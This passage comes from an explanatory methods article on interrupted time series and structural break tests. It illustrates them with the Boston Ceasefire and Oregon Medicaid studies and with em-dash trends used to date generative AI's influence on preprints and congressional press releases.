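Autocorrelation further limits the gain. Under the adjustment Contaldi used, 144 months with an autocorrelation of 0.6 carry about as much information as 36 independent months. If the analyst switched to weekly readings and the errors faded at the same speed in calendar time, neighbouring weeks would have a correlation of about 0.89. The 626 weekly readings would then carry about as much information as 37 independent ones.

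Linden (2025), in *A Comprehensive Simulation Study to Evaluate the Effect Size and Study Length*, suggests that researchers with a 12-month study could collect data weekly to obtain more points. This helps only as far as the extra readings contain new information. They would if they replaced a single snapshot, such as a survey held every October, but they add much less if a monthly figure already summarises everything that happened during the month.

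Not knowing the break date lowers power further, because searching for it requires a higher threshold. If a level shift is just large enough to give 80% power at a date fixed in advance, the statistic at the true date would exceed the search threshold only about 44% of the time. The search's overall power is slightly higher, since a neighbouring date may pass instead. Still, the shift would have to be about a third larger to restore 80% power at the true date. The thresholds are different for a slope change, and the analyst would need a simulation to find the loss of power.

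### What simulated studies show

These calculations assume a correct model and well-behaved errors. Public health researchers, who often use interrupted time series, have examined the method's power through simulation. They generate thousands of artificial series with a known break, run the regression on each, and count how often the estimated change is significant. They hoped to improve on rules of thumb that vary widely. Linden cites one requiring three points on each side of the event, while *Sample size requirements to evaluate policies in addiction research* (Beard, Brown and Shahab, 2025) cites others requiring 50 to 100 in total.

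Zhang, Wagner and Ross-Degnan (2011), in *Simulation-based power calculation for designing interrupted time series analyses*, tested autocorrelations from −0.9 to 0.9 and effect sizes of 0.5, 1 and 2. Linden explains that they defined effect size as the jump plus the change in slope per period, divided by the standard deviation. Power tended to fall as autocorrelation rose. They considered an effect size of 1 reasonably detectable in many practical settings, provided the series had a moderate or large number of points split equally before and after the event. They advised caution when the effect or the number of points was small.

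A break caused by AI is unlikely to divide a series equally. In a monthly series from January 2015 to September 2026, November 2022 is two-thirds of the way through. By the same arithmetic as above, the standard error of a slope change there is about a fifth larger than it would be with the bend in the middle.

Hawley, Ali and colleagues (2019), in *Sample size and power considerations for ordinary least squares interrupted time series*, also varied the number of people per time point. They simulated the share of patients with rheumatoid arthritis who had a joint replaced, starting from an average of 3.5%, and generated 1,000 datasets for each scenario. Their series had 6 to 50 time points, with about 150 to 5,700 patients per point. With 14 points on each side of the change, detecting a sudden fall of 34% with 80% power required more than 1,000 patients per point. When the fall was only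 15%, nearly all the designs with a sudden change lacked adequate power.

Sampling noise explains most of this. With 1,000 patients and a true share of 3.5%, the measured share varies by about 0.6 percentage points, while the 34% fall is 1.2 points. With 150 patients, the measured share varies by about 1.5 points, which is more than the fall. Asking 150 people a month whether a person or an AI system made their last big decision at work would also give a very noisy series.

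Hawley and colleagues found that spreading the same patients over more time points usually added very little power, except when the series was very short. This agrees with the comparison of monthly and annual averages. Their simulations had no autocorrelation, so power would be lower in series with positive autocorrelation.

In Hawley and colleagues' simulations of interrupted time series analysis, three points on each side of the intervention were enough when the effect was large and each point rested on a very large sample. *The performance of interrupted time series designs*, which concerns learning losses during pandemic school closures, also argues that the method doesn't always need many time points, but adds that it can struggle with several interventions or with effects of time that aren't linear. Indicators of human influence often have both problems, because the pandemic preceded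 generative AI by less than three years and people take up new tools gradually.

Linden simulated series of 10 to 100 periods, with 10,000 datasets for each scenario. Series of 10 periods gave unreliable results, and he advises caution below 20. A jump was generally easier to detect than a change of trend in series shorter than roughly 20 periods, and harder in longer ones.

Linden's worked example concerns a medical practice that wants to know how long it must use an AI transcription program before it can detect an effect on billing. The practice bills 500 units a week and expects the effect to build up gradually. Linden calculates that it needs 34 weeks of data, half of them after installation, for 80% power. He doesn't state how much billing varies from week to week, but his other simulations use a standard deviation of 1, which would give a result close to 34 weeks for a slope change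 of 0.2 units a week. A practice that bills 500 units a week would probably see much more variation. With a standard deviation of 20 units, the same calculation would require about 250 weeks.

### Estimating autocorrelation from few points

An analyst can widen the confidence intervals to allow for autocorrelation, but must first estimate how strong it is. Short series give poor estimates because the fitted lines follow slow runs of high or low values, so the residuals look less autocorrelated than the true errors are.

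In *Evaluation of statistical methods used in the analysis of interrupted time series*, Turner, Forbes and colleagues (2021) simulated 800 scenarios with 10,000 series in each. The series had 6 to 100 points and a break in the middle, with true autocorrelation between 0 and 0.8. On average, all the methods they compared estimated the jump and the slope change correctly, but they underestimated autocorrelation. With fewer than 24 points, the autocorrelation estimates were often negative. As a result, most confidence intervals were too narrow, and the rate of false positives exceeded the intended 5%.

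As a safeguard, analysts often run the Durbin-Watson test for autocorrelation and adjust only if the test detects some. With 48 points and a true autocorrelation of 0.2, the test detected it in 7% of the series, wrongly indicated no autocorrelation in 63%, and was inconclusive in the other 30%. With 24 points, it detected an autocorrelation of 0.8 only 26% of the time. Turner and colleagues recommend the test only for series of more than 100 points.

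For series of about 12 points or fewer, they recommend ordinary regression without adjusting for autocorrelation, because a very bad estimate of it did more harm than ignoring it. For longer series they prefer restricted maximum likelihood, which reduces the bias by accounting for the parameters the regression has already estimated. They advise using at least 24 points.

The choice of method can change a study's conclusion. Turner and colleagues reanalysed a hospital's record of *C. difficile* infections covering the 10 months before staff began cleaning rooms with bleach and the 24 months after. The estimated immediate drop was similar across methods, at 0.37 to 0.44 infections per 1,000 patient-days, but the p-value ranged from 0.002 to 0.095.

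This hospital's series was somewhat shorter than usual. In an earlier review of public health studies, Turner and colleagues found a median length of 48 points, a median estimated jump of 1.5 standard deviations, and a median slope change of 0.13 standard deviations per period. If errors are independent and the break is in the middle, a 48-point series needs a jump of about 1.7 standard deviations or a slope change of about 0.12 standard deviations per period for 80% power. The typical study therefore has borderline power even before any allowance for autocorrelation.

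### How many bends an annual series may have

Researchers who track annual cancer rates have set explicit limits on how much they will try to learn from a short series. Their method, *joinpoint regression*, fits straight segments that meet at each bend. The segments usually describe the logarithm of the rate, so that each one represents a constant percentage change per year. In Chen, Feuer and colleagues' *Joinpoint*, a presentation from the US National Cancer Institute (NCI), the data determine the number and location of the bends, within limits that the user selects. The NCI's Cancer Trends Progress Report uses these limits:

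| Data points | Most bends allowed |
|---|---|
| 2 to 6 | None |
| 7 to 11 | 1 |
| 12 to 16 | 2 |
| 17 to 21 | 3 |
| 22 to 26 | 4 |
| 27 or more | 5 |

Each segment must contain at least three points, and the rules keep bends away from both ends of the series. When a series has six points or fewer, the NCI's analysts don't look for a bend and only test the change between consecutive points. The five-point series on congressional press releases, discussed later, would fall into this group.

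These limits are conventions, set partly by computing time. NCI's *V 5.0* update to the joinpoint software raised the default maximum for long series from five bends to six or seven because a new way of choosing the number of bends runs much faster. The new method combines two penalties for extra bends. The smaller penalty works better when the changes in slope are small, and the larger one when they are moderate or large. An analyst doesn't know the true size of the changes in advance, so the software sets the balance between the penalties from features of the data.

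The table gives the number of bends an analyst may look for, but the data may not reliably show that many. An analyst may look for two bends in a 12-point series, although even a single bend after the ninth point has to exceed 1.2s a year for the test to have a good chance of finding it.

### Breaks near the end of the series

A search with 15% trimming cannot place a break in the last 22 months of a 144-month series. Adding older data lengthens this excluded period, because it is a percentage of the whole series. With 50 years of monthly data, the search could not place a break in the most recent seven and a half years. The joinpoint rule uses a fixed number of points instead, but in annual data even three points cover a long time. In an annual series from 2015 to 2026, the rule excludes a bend in 2025 or 2026.

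Trimming is only part of the problem, since a recent slope change has had little time to move the series away from its old path. Suppose the analyst knows the date and needs no search. In a 144-month series with independent errors and lines that meet, the smallest detectable slope change is:

| Months since the bend | Smallest detectable change per year |
|---|---|
| 12 | 1.5m |
| 24 | 0.64m |
| 36 | 0.41m |

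To be detected one year after the bend, a change must be almost four times as large as one tested for after three years. A retrospective test is therefore a poor way to detect a change that happened last year. Methods that test for breaks as data arrive, discussed later, also need evidence to accumulate.

### Gradual bends

Linden compares two prompts in an electronic health record. One requires doctors to perform a task with every new patient, which should produce a sudden jump. The other only suggests the task, so any effect will probably be small and take a long time to detect. Much AI adoption is closer to the second case, with a few people changing how they work each month.

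The interrupted time series equation allows for a gradual effect, but assumes that the slope changes all at once. If the change speeds up over time, the estimated date will be late even without noise. Suppose an indicator begins to fall away from a well-established trend in November 2022, and the gap grows with the square of the time elapsed. If the analyst fits two joined lines to data up to September 2026, the best-fitting bend comes 29% of the way through the decline, around the end of 2023. If the gap instead grows at a constant rate but the analyst searches for a level shift, the best-fitting date is a third of the way through, in early 2024.

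An accelerating change is also easier to miss than a steady one. In this example, adding a bend reduces the squared error by only about 60% as much as it would for a steady decline that ends at the same point. The final gap would have to be about 30% larger to be equally detectable. An analyst therefore shouldn't reject a cause that began to act in 2022 just because the estimated break falls in early 2024.

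### Wandering series that appear to break

Short series can also appear to contain breaks that never happened. The worst case is a random walk, because its accumulated steps usually give the first and second halves of the series quite different averages.

The formula for W, the statistic for a change in average, shows how badly this misleads the test. In a random walk of n months, measured in units of one typical step, the squared difference between the averages of the two halves is about n/3. The variance within each half is about n/12. Therefore

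W ≈ (n/3) / [(n/12) × (4/n)] = n

For a series of 144 months, W is typically on the order of 100, far above the 8.68 at which a search reports a break at the 5% level. More data don't help, because W grows with the length of the series.

*Spurious Break* (Nunes, Kuan and Newbold, 1995) showed that when a series wanders but has no break, the estimated break date still tends to fall near the middle. This result came from simulations, according to Bai's 1996 working paper, *A Note on Spurious Break and Regime Shift in Cointegrating Relationship*, which supplied a proof. Bai published a proof in *A Note on Spurious Break* (1998). Letting the data choose the number of breaks doesn't solve the problem. *Spurious number of breaks* (Nunes, Newbold and Kuan, 1996) used the Bayesian information criterion to make this choice and found that it selects too many breaks in such a series.

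The tendency towards the middle is especially awkward here because the midpoint of a monthly series from January 2019 to September 2026 is November 2022, the month ChatGPT was released. Someone who starts the series just before the pandemic could find a break in that month in an indicator that AI had not affected. A simple check is to start the series in a different year. If the estimated break moves with the midpoint, it is probably spurious.

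A more thorough approach is to analyse the monthly changes instead of the levels, since the changes in a random walk are independent. Even then, only large bends can be detected reliably. With 144 months of data and a bend three-quarters of the way through, the yearly trend must shift by about 6.5 times the size of a typical monthly move for the test to have 80% power. If the series moves by half a point in a typical month, the trend must shift by more than three points per year.

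The analyst may not know whether to model a series in levels or in changes. A short random walk can look much like a series that returns slowly to its trend, and the methods Turner and colleagues tested underestimate how persistent the errors in short series are. If a break is significant in only one of the two models, the evidence for it is weak.

### What a null result means

Beard and colleagues point out that a non-significant result from an underpowered study doesn't necessarily mean there was no effect. The confidence interval better shows what the data can rule out. Suppose the insurance company's 12 annual figures have a standard deviation of one point around the trend, and the estimated slope change is −0.3 points a year. The 95% interval runs from about −1.3 to +0.7, which makes a change of −3 points a year very unlikely. But the data fit an extra loss of one point a year as well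 as they fit a small gain.

The Cancer Trends Progress Report makes a similar distinction in its labels. It calls a trend "stable" only if the estimate is within 0.5% a year of zero and is not statistically significant. A larger estimate that isn't significant is a "non-significant change". This is better than treating both as evidence of no change, but a very noisy series can still be labelled "stable" because its estimate happens to be close to zero.

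Counting null results across many indicators can be misleading. If 30 independent annual indicators all changed slope by half a standard deviation per year after the ninth of 12 points, testing each one would detect only about five of the changes. A headline that 25 of 30 indicators showed no significant change would be accurate, even though all 30 had changed.

A null result applies only to the dates and the kind of break that the analyst tested. A search with trimming, which excludes dates near the start and end of the series, provides no evidence about breaks in those months, and a test for a jump may miss a gradual decline.

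Analysts can make a null result more informative by deciding beforehand what size of change would matter and checking whether their series could detect it. Beard and colleagues provide a free online tool that calculates the smallest detectable change from an existing series' length, noise and autocorrelation. For the insurance company, an extra loss of half a point a year might matter. With nine annual figures before the bend, the company would need about ten more after it to have an 80% chance of detecting that loss.

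## Checks against cases where the cause is known

Even when a series is long enough to establish a break, the test shows only that something changed at about that time. An analyst who finds a plausible event near the date still has to ask whether it caused the change. Cases where evidence from outside the series also bears on the cause can help analysts judge how risky it is to attribute a break to a nearby event. Randomised trials provide the firmest such evidence, because chance decides who receives the treatment. A police programme in Boston has weaker outside evidence but resembles the AI problem more closely, because researchers there had one noisy series, a suspected cause and no exact start date.

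### Youth homicide in Boston

In Operation Ceasefire, Boston's police, social workers and clergy warned members of violent gangs that any shooting would bring intense enforcement against the whole gang, and offered help to those who wanted to leave. According to *Youth Homicides in Boston*, the documentation for a public copy of the data, the operation began in late spring 1996 as part of the Boston Gun Project, which had started in early 1995. Any effect might have begun with the first warnings or only after word had spread.

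The programme had no control group and no exact implementation date, so Piehl, Cooper and colleagues (2003), in *Testing for Structural Breaks in the Evaluation of Programs*, searched for the break instead of assuming when it happened. The series consists of monthly counts of youth homicides from January 1992 to May 1998. The data also include homicides among adults aged 35 to 44 and the teenage unemployment rate, which can help to account for citywide changes in violence and in young people's prospects. Because the standard thresholds assume a long series, Piehl and colleagues also ran their own simulations. They concluded that youth homicide incidents fell by about 60% shortly after the programme's unveiling. (Three of the four researchers had worked on the project that developed Ceasefire, which makes independent checks more valuable.)

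The break is hard to dispute. In an earlier evaluation, published in 2001, Braga, Kennedy and colleagues reported an average of 3.5 youth homicides a month before Ceasefire and 1.3 after it. If homicides occurred independently, the test statistic for a break in June 1996 would be about 40, far above the search threshold of 8.68. Bai's formula would date the break to within about eight months either way. That interval includes Ceasefire, but also anything else that changed in Boston between late 1995 and early 1997.

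Violence was also falling elsewhere. An article in the magazine Governing reports that Boston's homicide rate fell by 80% between 1990 and 1999, but that crime also fell sharply in other cities, including some that did little innovative policing. Adult homicides in Boston only partly control for this national decline. They would reflect causes that affect all ages, such as better emergency medicine. But the surge in American homicides that ended in the early 1990s had mainly involved teenagers and young men, so the decline that followed would also have been mostly among the young.

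Other cities make a better control. Rosenfeld, Fornango and Baumer (2005), in *Did Ceasefire, Compstat, and Exile Reduce Homicide*, estimated homicide trends in the 95 largest US cities to check whether three cities with famous policing programmes had done better than comparable ones. New York's trend matched those of other large cities, which suggests its programme had no effect. Richmond, Virginia, had a significantly larger fall. Boston's homicides also fell more than those of comparable cities, but Rosenfeld and colleagues considered the numbers too small for a robust conclusion. A city's series can therefore have a clear break when the data are too sparse to show whether the city departed from a national trend.

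Braga, Hureau and Papachristos (2014), in *Deterring Gang-Involved Gun Violence*, acknowledged that the original design had left the size of the effect uncertain and had provided no direct evidence about the gangs that received the warnings. They compared those gangs with similar Boston gangs that had not received them, and estimated that Ceasefire reduced shootings by 31%. This figure isn't directly comparable with the 60%, because shootings and homicides are different outcomes and the comparison gangs may have heard about the warnings too. It is still evidence that the programme had some effect, and a reason not to credit it with the whole break. The National League of Cities' *Boston, MA Group Violence Intervention* still associates Ceasefire with a 63% reduction in youth homicide victims.

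### The Oregon health insurance lottery

A randomised trial allows a more direct check. Researchers discard the trial's control group, analyse the treated group as a single interrupted time series, and compare the result with that of the full trial. Svoronos's doctoral dissertation, *Evaluating Health Interventions Over Time*, uses two of these "within-study comparisons" to test whether the single-series method is valid.

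Baicker and Svoronos (2019) used Oregon's 2008 Medicaid lottery in *Testing the Validity of the Single Interrupted Time Series Design*. The state could extend Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, to only some of the adults who wanted it, so it drew names at random from a waiting list of about 90,000 people to decide who could apply. In *Medicaid Increases Emergency-Department Use* (2014), Taubman, Allen and colleagues had already reported from the lottery that coverage increased visits to hospital emergency departments by 0.41 per person over about 18 months, or 40% of the control group's average.

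When Baicker and Svoronos treated the data as a single series, they found a large, statistically significant effect in the opposite direction. An evaluator without the control group would have concluded that Medicaid reduced emergency department visits. Neither a search for an unknown date nor low statistical power explains this error.

A likely explanation is that people sign up for insurance when their health is getting worse. Suppose that in the year before they sign up, a group's emergency visits rise from 60 to 72 per 1,000 people a month. If that trend continued for six more months, visits would reach 78. But many illnesses pass, so without insurance visits would have fallen to 50. If insurance adds 40%, they are 70 instead. In the single series, visits are then 8 below the old trend, although insurance caused 20 more. People who signed up but lost the lottery would have had the same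 rise and fall without insurance, so comparing the two groups gives the right answer.

In *The Effect of Medicaid on Crime*, Finkelstein, Miller and Baicker also used the lottery and found no statistically significant effect of coverage on criminal charges or convictions. Their confidence intervals rule out most of the crime reductions estimated in non-randomised studies. Many of those studies had a control group, usually states that had not expanded Medicaid, so a control group does not guarantee a correct answer. However, the studies covered different populations, which may explain part of the gap.

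### Nine comparisons with cluster-randomised trials

Single-series analysis has done better in other comparisons. Fretheim (2025), in *Evaluating health system interventions*, looks back on work that began with a Norwegian trial of a programme to improve doctors' prescribing. A 2013 reanalysis of the treated practices alone gave an effect of 12%, which was within the confidence interval of the trial's 9% estimate. A summary by the Commonwealth Fund describes the two methods as equally valid but notes that the finding came from only one case.

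In *A reanalysis of cluster randomized trials showed interrupted time-series studies were valuable*, Fretheim, Zhang and colleagues (2015) then looked for more trials that had randomly assigned whole clinics, hospitals or care homes. From 524 candidate reports they obtained 19 datasets, eight of them suitable. One trial tested two interventions, so there were nine comparisons, including the original Norwegian one. The team fitted the interrupted time series equation to the treated group and calculated the effect halfway through the follow-up period as b2 plus b3 times half the period's length. In eight of the nine comparisons, the confidence intervals from the different methods overlapped.

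That is a generous definition of agreement. Five of the comparisons had only three to five time points on at least one side of the intervention, which produced wide intervals that could overlap with almost anything. Even with more data, overlapping intervals can hide a real disagreement. One trial tested whether dedicated chest pain units reduced hospital admissions:

| Analysis | Change in share admitted (percentage points) | 95% interval |
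|---|---|---|
| Conventional trial analysis | +1.5 | −2.7 to +5.8 |
| Treated hospitals as a single series | −5.2 | −9.0 to −1.3 |
| Treated minus control hospitals, as a series | −8.1 | −14.6 to −1.6 |

The first two intervals overlap, but the estimates have opposite signs. If the estimates were independent, they would differ by about 2.3 standard errors, enough to count as significant. The error may lie in the conventional analysis rather than in the single series. Before the units opened, admissions had been rising slightly in the treated hospitals and falling slightly in the others, and the conventional analysis did not account for these trends. A trial with few hospitals is therefore an imperfect benchmark.

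The one clear failure, in an English trial, is more worrying. Researchers added brief educational messages to the laboratory reports sent to doctors treating diabetes. The share of tests that met a target for blood sugar had been falling, but stopped when the messages began. The series had 24 points before the change and 35 after it, based on 68,007 tests, so it was longer and less noisy than many indicators of human influence. But the same bend appeared among the patients of doctors who received no messages. Fretheim and colleagues could find no plausible reason why both groups changed at once. When they subtracted the control series from the treated one at each time point and analysed the difference, the result was similar to the trial's.

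Only four of the comparisons had at least six time points on each side, which Fretheim and colleagues considered the minimum for reliable results. Analyzing the single series gave a misleading result in one of those four, the diabetes comparison. Four cases are too few to estimate an error rate, and an analyst who had only the diabetes series would have seen no sign that its result was misleading.

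### Why the single series failed in Oregon but often worked elsewhere

The trials differ most clearly in how people came to receive the treatment. Oregon's applicants chose when to seek insurance, for reasons connected to the outcome. In Fretheim and colleagues' trials, researchers introduced a change into clinics, hospitals and care homes that served a continuing flow of patients. A recent rise in the outcome had not led those patients to join the study.

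The method also depends on the assumption that the earlier trend would have continued. An electronic alert system that reminded doctors to record their patients' medical problems is close to the ideal case. The number of recorded problems jumped as soon as the alerts began, nothing changed among doctors without them, and all the methods gave very similar estimates. In a trial of fall prevention in New Zealand care homes, by contrast, falls were increasing rapidly before the programme began, for reasons Fretheim and colleagues could not explain. Extending that rise forward gives a poor prediction of what would have happened without the programme.

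A sharp start helps because few other causes can produce a sudden jump in the same week. Bruckner (2020), in *Interrupted Time-Series Designs for Policy and Intervention Analysis*, lists a "well-defined time of onset" among the features that make a problem suitable for an interrupted time-series design. When an intervention took time to introduce, Fretheim and colleagues left the transition period out of the regression. Oregon drew its lottery winners in several rounds between March and September 2008, and people then had to apply, so coverage arrived over many months. This gave applicants' health more time to change for other reasons.

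### How much a matching date is worth

Suppose a monthly series runs from January 2015 to September 2026, and a search that excludes the first and last 15% of months finds a break that the analyst can date to within a year either way. The search could have placed the break in any of 99 months, 25 of which are within a year of ChatGPT's release. A cause unrelated to AI that was equally likely to act in any of the 99 months would produce a break in that window about one time in four. Even if AI were certain to produce a break there, finding one would multiply the odds that AI was responsible by only about four.

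Four is too generous in practice, because competing shocks were not spread evenly over the period. The recovery from the pandemic and the rise in interest rates both fall partly within the same two years. An analyst who also accepts a match with the release of any later AI model has even weaker evidence, since companies have released important models so often that almost any date after 2022 is close to a release.

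A control series adds more because it tests a specific alternative explanation. The control can be another group or another outcome for the same group. *Effect of family medicine groups on visits to the emergency department* examines a primary care reform in Quebec using emergency visits by people with diabetes. Its control is the same patients' visits for appendicitis. Better primary care should not prevent those visits, but changes in the hospital system would affect them.

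Subtracting a control can make an estimate less precise. If the two series have independent errors of equal size, the standard error of their difference is about 1.4 times that of either one. In the chest pain trial, the confidence interval widened from 7.7 to 13 points. Subtraction reduces noise only when the correlation between the errors is above 0.5, which is more likely if the control shares most of the influences on the main series.

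Testing placebo dates, as researchers studying Reddit have done at scale, also strengthens the case for a cause, but it cannot rule out that a different shock produced the break. The diabetes series could have passed every placebo test at an earlier date, and the conclusion would still have been wrong.

The most demanding test is whether the response grows with exposure to AI. The insurance company in the earlier examples could sort its claims by how easily AI can handle them. Suppose the human share of decisions falls by 6 points for routine claims, by 3 for mixed ones, and not at all for disputed injuries. A company-wide reorganisation would not obviously produce that pattern. The analyst should rank the claims before looking at the outcomes, and should ask whether a competing shock would follow the same ranking. Such overlap is a serious problem for employment, because rising interest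 rates hit technology companies particularly hard, and their staff are among the workers most exposed to AI.

### What a slowly adopted technology lacks

Generative AI had a clear release date, but its use spread gradually, so the estimated break may come well after the effect begins. An analyst who accepts a break in early 2024 as a sign of AI's effect must also consider everything else that changed in 2023 or 2024. Allowing for slow adoption makes it harder to reject the hypothesis that AI caused the break, and it makes a matching date weaker evidence for that hypothesis.

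As AI tools spread, they also affect the control series. If AI lowers the main series by 6 points and the control by 3, subtracting the control's change from the main series' change gives an effect of 3 points instead of 6. The error grows as adoption in the control group catches up, so an analyst might see the gap closing and wrongly conclude that AI's influence had faded.

Selection is a problem whenever researchers compare adopters with non-adopters or follow adopters over time. A company may buy an AI system because its backlog of claims is growing, just as people in Oregon may have sought insurance because they were ill. If the backlog would have shrunk anyway, a researcher who has only that company's series will wrongly attribute the improvement to the system. Ranking companies or tasks by how useful AI should be to them, based on information from before the tools existed, is safer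 than grouping them by whether they adopted.

The pandemic also left many series without a stable earlier trend. Placebo dates before late 2022 still work for chatbots, but not for recommendation systems, which were already in use by then. The exposure test is least affected by slow adoption because it relies on differences between tasks or groups, which can persist even if the month when the effect began is unknown.

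Occasionally an outside decision gives a precise date for a possible break. In the spring of 2023, OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy for about four weeks after an order from the country's data protection authority. If ChatGPT had already changed how Italians did some task, a weekly series for that task should have moved back towards its old level during the block and away from it again afterwards. The same series in neighbouring countries should not have shown these shifts.

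## Writing style in preprints and congressional press releases

An em-dash is the long dash that sets off part of a sentence. Standard keyboards have no key for it, so most people rarely type it, but chatbots such as ChatGPT use it often. Many readers now treat it as a sign of AI-written text, although plenty of people used it long before chatbots existed. In two large collections of documents, em-dashes became much more common, but only well after November 2022, the usual reference date.

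### Em-dashes in medical preprints

Czuma (2026), in *em—ergence of the em—dash*, examined papers on medRxiv, a server where health researchers post their work before peer review. He checked whether each paper's discussion section, in which authors interpret their results, contained at least one em-dash. Before computing the main results, he deposited his analysis plan with the Open Science Framework, an online research repository, and set the dividing date at 30 November 2022, the day of ChatGPT's release. The 69,632 preprints gave these figures:

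| Year | Discussions with an em-dash |
|---|---|
| 2020 | 4.0% |
| 2021 | 4.6% |
| 2022 | 4.0% |
| 2023 | 4.4% |
| 2024 | 8.0% |
| 2025 | 20.3% |

The share averaged 4.2% before the dividing date and 11.6% after it. These averages don't show that the share barely changed in the first year after ChatGPT's release.

Czuma also fitted the interrupted time series equation to 24 quarters of data, with the break fixed at ChatGPT's release. The odds of finding an em-dash were almost flat before the release and grew about 22% faster per quarter afterwards. The estimated jump at the release was negative. Taken literally, it means the odds immediately fell by 55%, which would have cut the share from about 4% to about 2%, but no such drop occurred.

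The false drop suggests that the break date is too early. The model fits a single line to the period after the release, which has a flat year followed by a steep climb, and a line steep enough for 2025 starts too low in 2023. In the insurance example, a break fixed a year too early caused the opposite error, an upward jump that never occurred.

Czuma ran two tests that could have undermined his interpretation. In the first, he split the preprints from before ChatGPT's release at a placebo date in June 2021. The share with an em-dash differed by just 0.13 percentage points between the two periods (95% interval −0.33 to +0.58), so there is little sign of an earlier drift.

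The second test looked at sections that authors are unlikely to polish with AI. The share with an em-dash rose from 0.22% to 0.46% in acknowledgments and stayed at practically zero in data availability statements. Czuma regards the effect in these sections as essentially absent. The rise in acknowledgments is tiny in percentage points, but the share still doubled, compared with a 2.7-fold rise in discussions. This makes acknowledgments a weaker control than they first appear, because either something besides AI made em-dashes more common throughout the papers, or some authors used AI for their acknowledgments too.

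In 2025, 3.6% of the preprints included a statement that AI was used to prepare the manuscript. Of these, 32% had an em-dash in the discussion, compared with 20% of the rest, which supports a link between em-dashes and AI. However, declared users account for very little of the overall rise. If AI caused most of it, the great majority of authors who used AI either did not declare it or made declarations that the search program missed.

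### Em-dashes in congressional press releases

Czuma (2026), in *the em—dash em—beds in Congress*, did a similar study of 146,239 press releases from 480 offices of members of the US Congress. He counted em-dashes without spaces around them, because the style guide that most American press offices follow puts spaces around dashes. The number per 1,000 characters was 0.0997 in 2021, 0.1035 in 2022, 0.1047 in 2023, 0.1157 in 2024 and 0.2167 in 2025.

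Czuma reports that about 97% of the total increase came in 2025. The published averages for the 224 offices present in every year give the same figure, but those for all offices imply 86%. Either way, a reader who knew only that the density had risen "since ChatGPT" would date the rise about two years too early.

The regression with its break fixed at November 2022 again gives a misleading drop. In the version based on individual press releases, the density falls by 24% at the break and then grows by 45% a year. Czuma describes the fall as, if anything, a temporary dip, but the density in 2023 was slightly higher than in 2022. The dip may come from fitting a straight line to a delayed rise. Suppose a density stays flat for eight quarters after November 2022, then doubles and stays at that level for four more. A line fitted to the logarithms of those 12 figures starts about 18% too low and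 rises by about 36% a year, so the model would show a dip and steady growth that are not in the series.

The early date also made the study's main result look fragile. Czuma had decided in advance to count an increase as practically important only if the later density was at least 1.5 times the earlier one and at least 0.05 higher. When he pooled all the text from 2023 to 2025, the ratio was 1.55 and the result passed. When he averaged the three annual densities instead, the ratio was 1.43 and the result failed. Pooling gave a higher ratio because 2025 had the most releases and so carried the most weight. The choice of method matters only because the "after" period includes two years in which little changed. The density in 2025 alone was 2.1 times that of 2021–2022.

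### The failed validation check

Press releases usually begin with a city's name followed by an em-dash. Czuma's program removed these openings so that he would count only the dashes in the prose. His plan allowed at most 2% of releases to have an em-dash left near the start, and allowed that rate to change by no more than one percentage point between 2021 and 2025. The annual rate ranged from 3.9% to 7.0% and fell by 2.1 points over the period. The plan also required him to check a sample of 300 releases by hand before the main count, but he did so afterward. Because the study failed its own validation check, Czuma calls his interpretation exploratory rather than confirmed.

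The leftover dashes probably did not create the rise. Most of them have spaces around them, so the main measure excludes them. They were also most common in 2021, when they would have raised the starting level and made the later increase look smaller. When Czuma excluded the first 120 characters of every release, the ratio stayed at 1.55. These are good reasons to trust the trend, but he found them after seeing the result, and a threshold set in advance is meant to stop researchers from explaining away a failure.

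A change in the software that extracts text from congressional websites could also have caused the bend in the series. If the software had started turning hyphens into em-dashes, for example, hyphens would have become rarer, but their density stayed close to 2.7 per 1,000 characters throughout. Czuma found no sudden change in the length of the extracted releases at the end of 2024.

### Searching for the break in five annual figures

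The five annual densities are few enough to search by hand for the level shift that leaves the smallest squared error. With a break after 2022, the averages before and after it are 0.1016 and 0.1457. The first two years fit almost perfectly, but 2023 and 2024 lie well below the later average and 2025 lies far above it. The full search gives:

| Break placed after | Squared error left | Years after the break |
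|---|---|---|
| No break | 0.0100 | |
| 2021 | 0.0090 | 4 |
| 2022 | 0.0076 | 3 |
| 2023 | 0.0051 | 2 |
| 2024 | 0.00014 | 1 |

A break after 2024 leaves about 1/54 as much error as a break after 2022. If the search allowed every date, the estimated break would be two years later than the usual reference date.

The better break has only one year after it. A single figure always equals its own average, so 2025 adds nothing to the squared error, whatever its value. Any series with one odd year at the end would produce the same pattern. A minimum segment length is meant to prevent this. If each segment must contain at least two years, the search chooses a break after 2023, which leaves a large error and falls where the density hardly changed. With a minimum of three years, a series of five figures cannot contain a break.

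The annual figures are still good evidence that something unusual happened in 2025. Density that year was 0.111 above the average of the previous four years, about 16 times the standard deviation of those four years. But the annual figures are not enough to tell whether this was a lasting new level, the start of a continuing rise or a one-year spike.

Czuma publishes 20 quarterly figures, four of them after the end of 2024, which is enough to test for a break there under the usual 15% rule. That break leaves a squared error of 0.0033, compared with 0.033 for a break at the end of 2022. The test statistic is about 210, far above the search threshold of 8.68. Even allowing for the short series and some autocorrelation, the evidence for a break is strong. The density rose from 0.130 in the last quarter of 2024 to 0.193 and then 0.241 in the next two quarters, then fell to about 0.217 in the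 second half of 2025. This looks more like a move to a new level than a steady climb, but four quarters are little evidence that the new level will last.

### A new Congress as a competing shock

The shift is so large compared with the quarterly noise that Bai's formula dates it to within one quarter. But other changes around that time could also explain the shift. In January 2025, a new Congress began, a new administration took office, and control of the Senate changed hands. Many offices hired new staff, who may have brought different writing habits, and a shift in political tone could have changed how existing staff wrote.

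The density rose from 0.103 to 0.192 in the 224 offices present every year, so newly covered offices do not explain the rise, though the same office may have had different writers over time. Czuma also compared the parties, since a change driven by the incoming majority should have appeared mainly among Republicans. In continuing offices, the density rose to about 1.9 times its earlier level for both parties, and both had already risen in the first quarter of 2025. This counts against a simple partisan explanation, though staff turnover could have affected both parties.

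Offices also hired new staff in January 2023, when the previous Congress began and control of the House of Representatives changed hands, but the annual em-dash density rose only from 0.1035 to 0.1047. Turnover alone therefore does not usually double em-dash use, although it might if the new staff already used chatbots. In that case, AI and turnover would both be causes.

The medRxiv figures are also a useful comparison because American elections do not affect who writes medical papers. The share of medRxiv discussions with an em-dash rose 2.5-fold between 2024 and 2025, but it had already nearly doubled the year before, when congressional press releases showed only a small rise. AI is the most plausible common cause, but the sudden start in Congress is still unexplained, and turnover may be part of the reason. Records of when each office hired its press staff, or first allowed them to use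 a chatbot, would help separate the effects of AI and turnover.

### Placebo dates and news headlines

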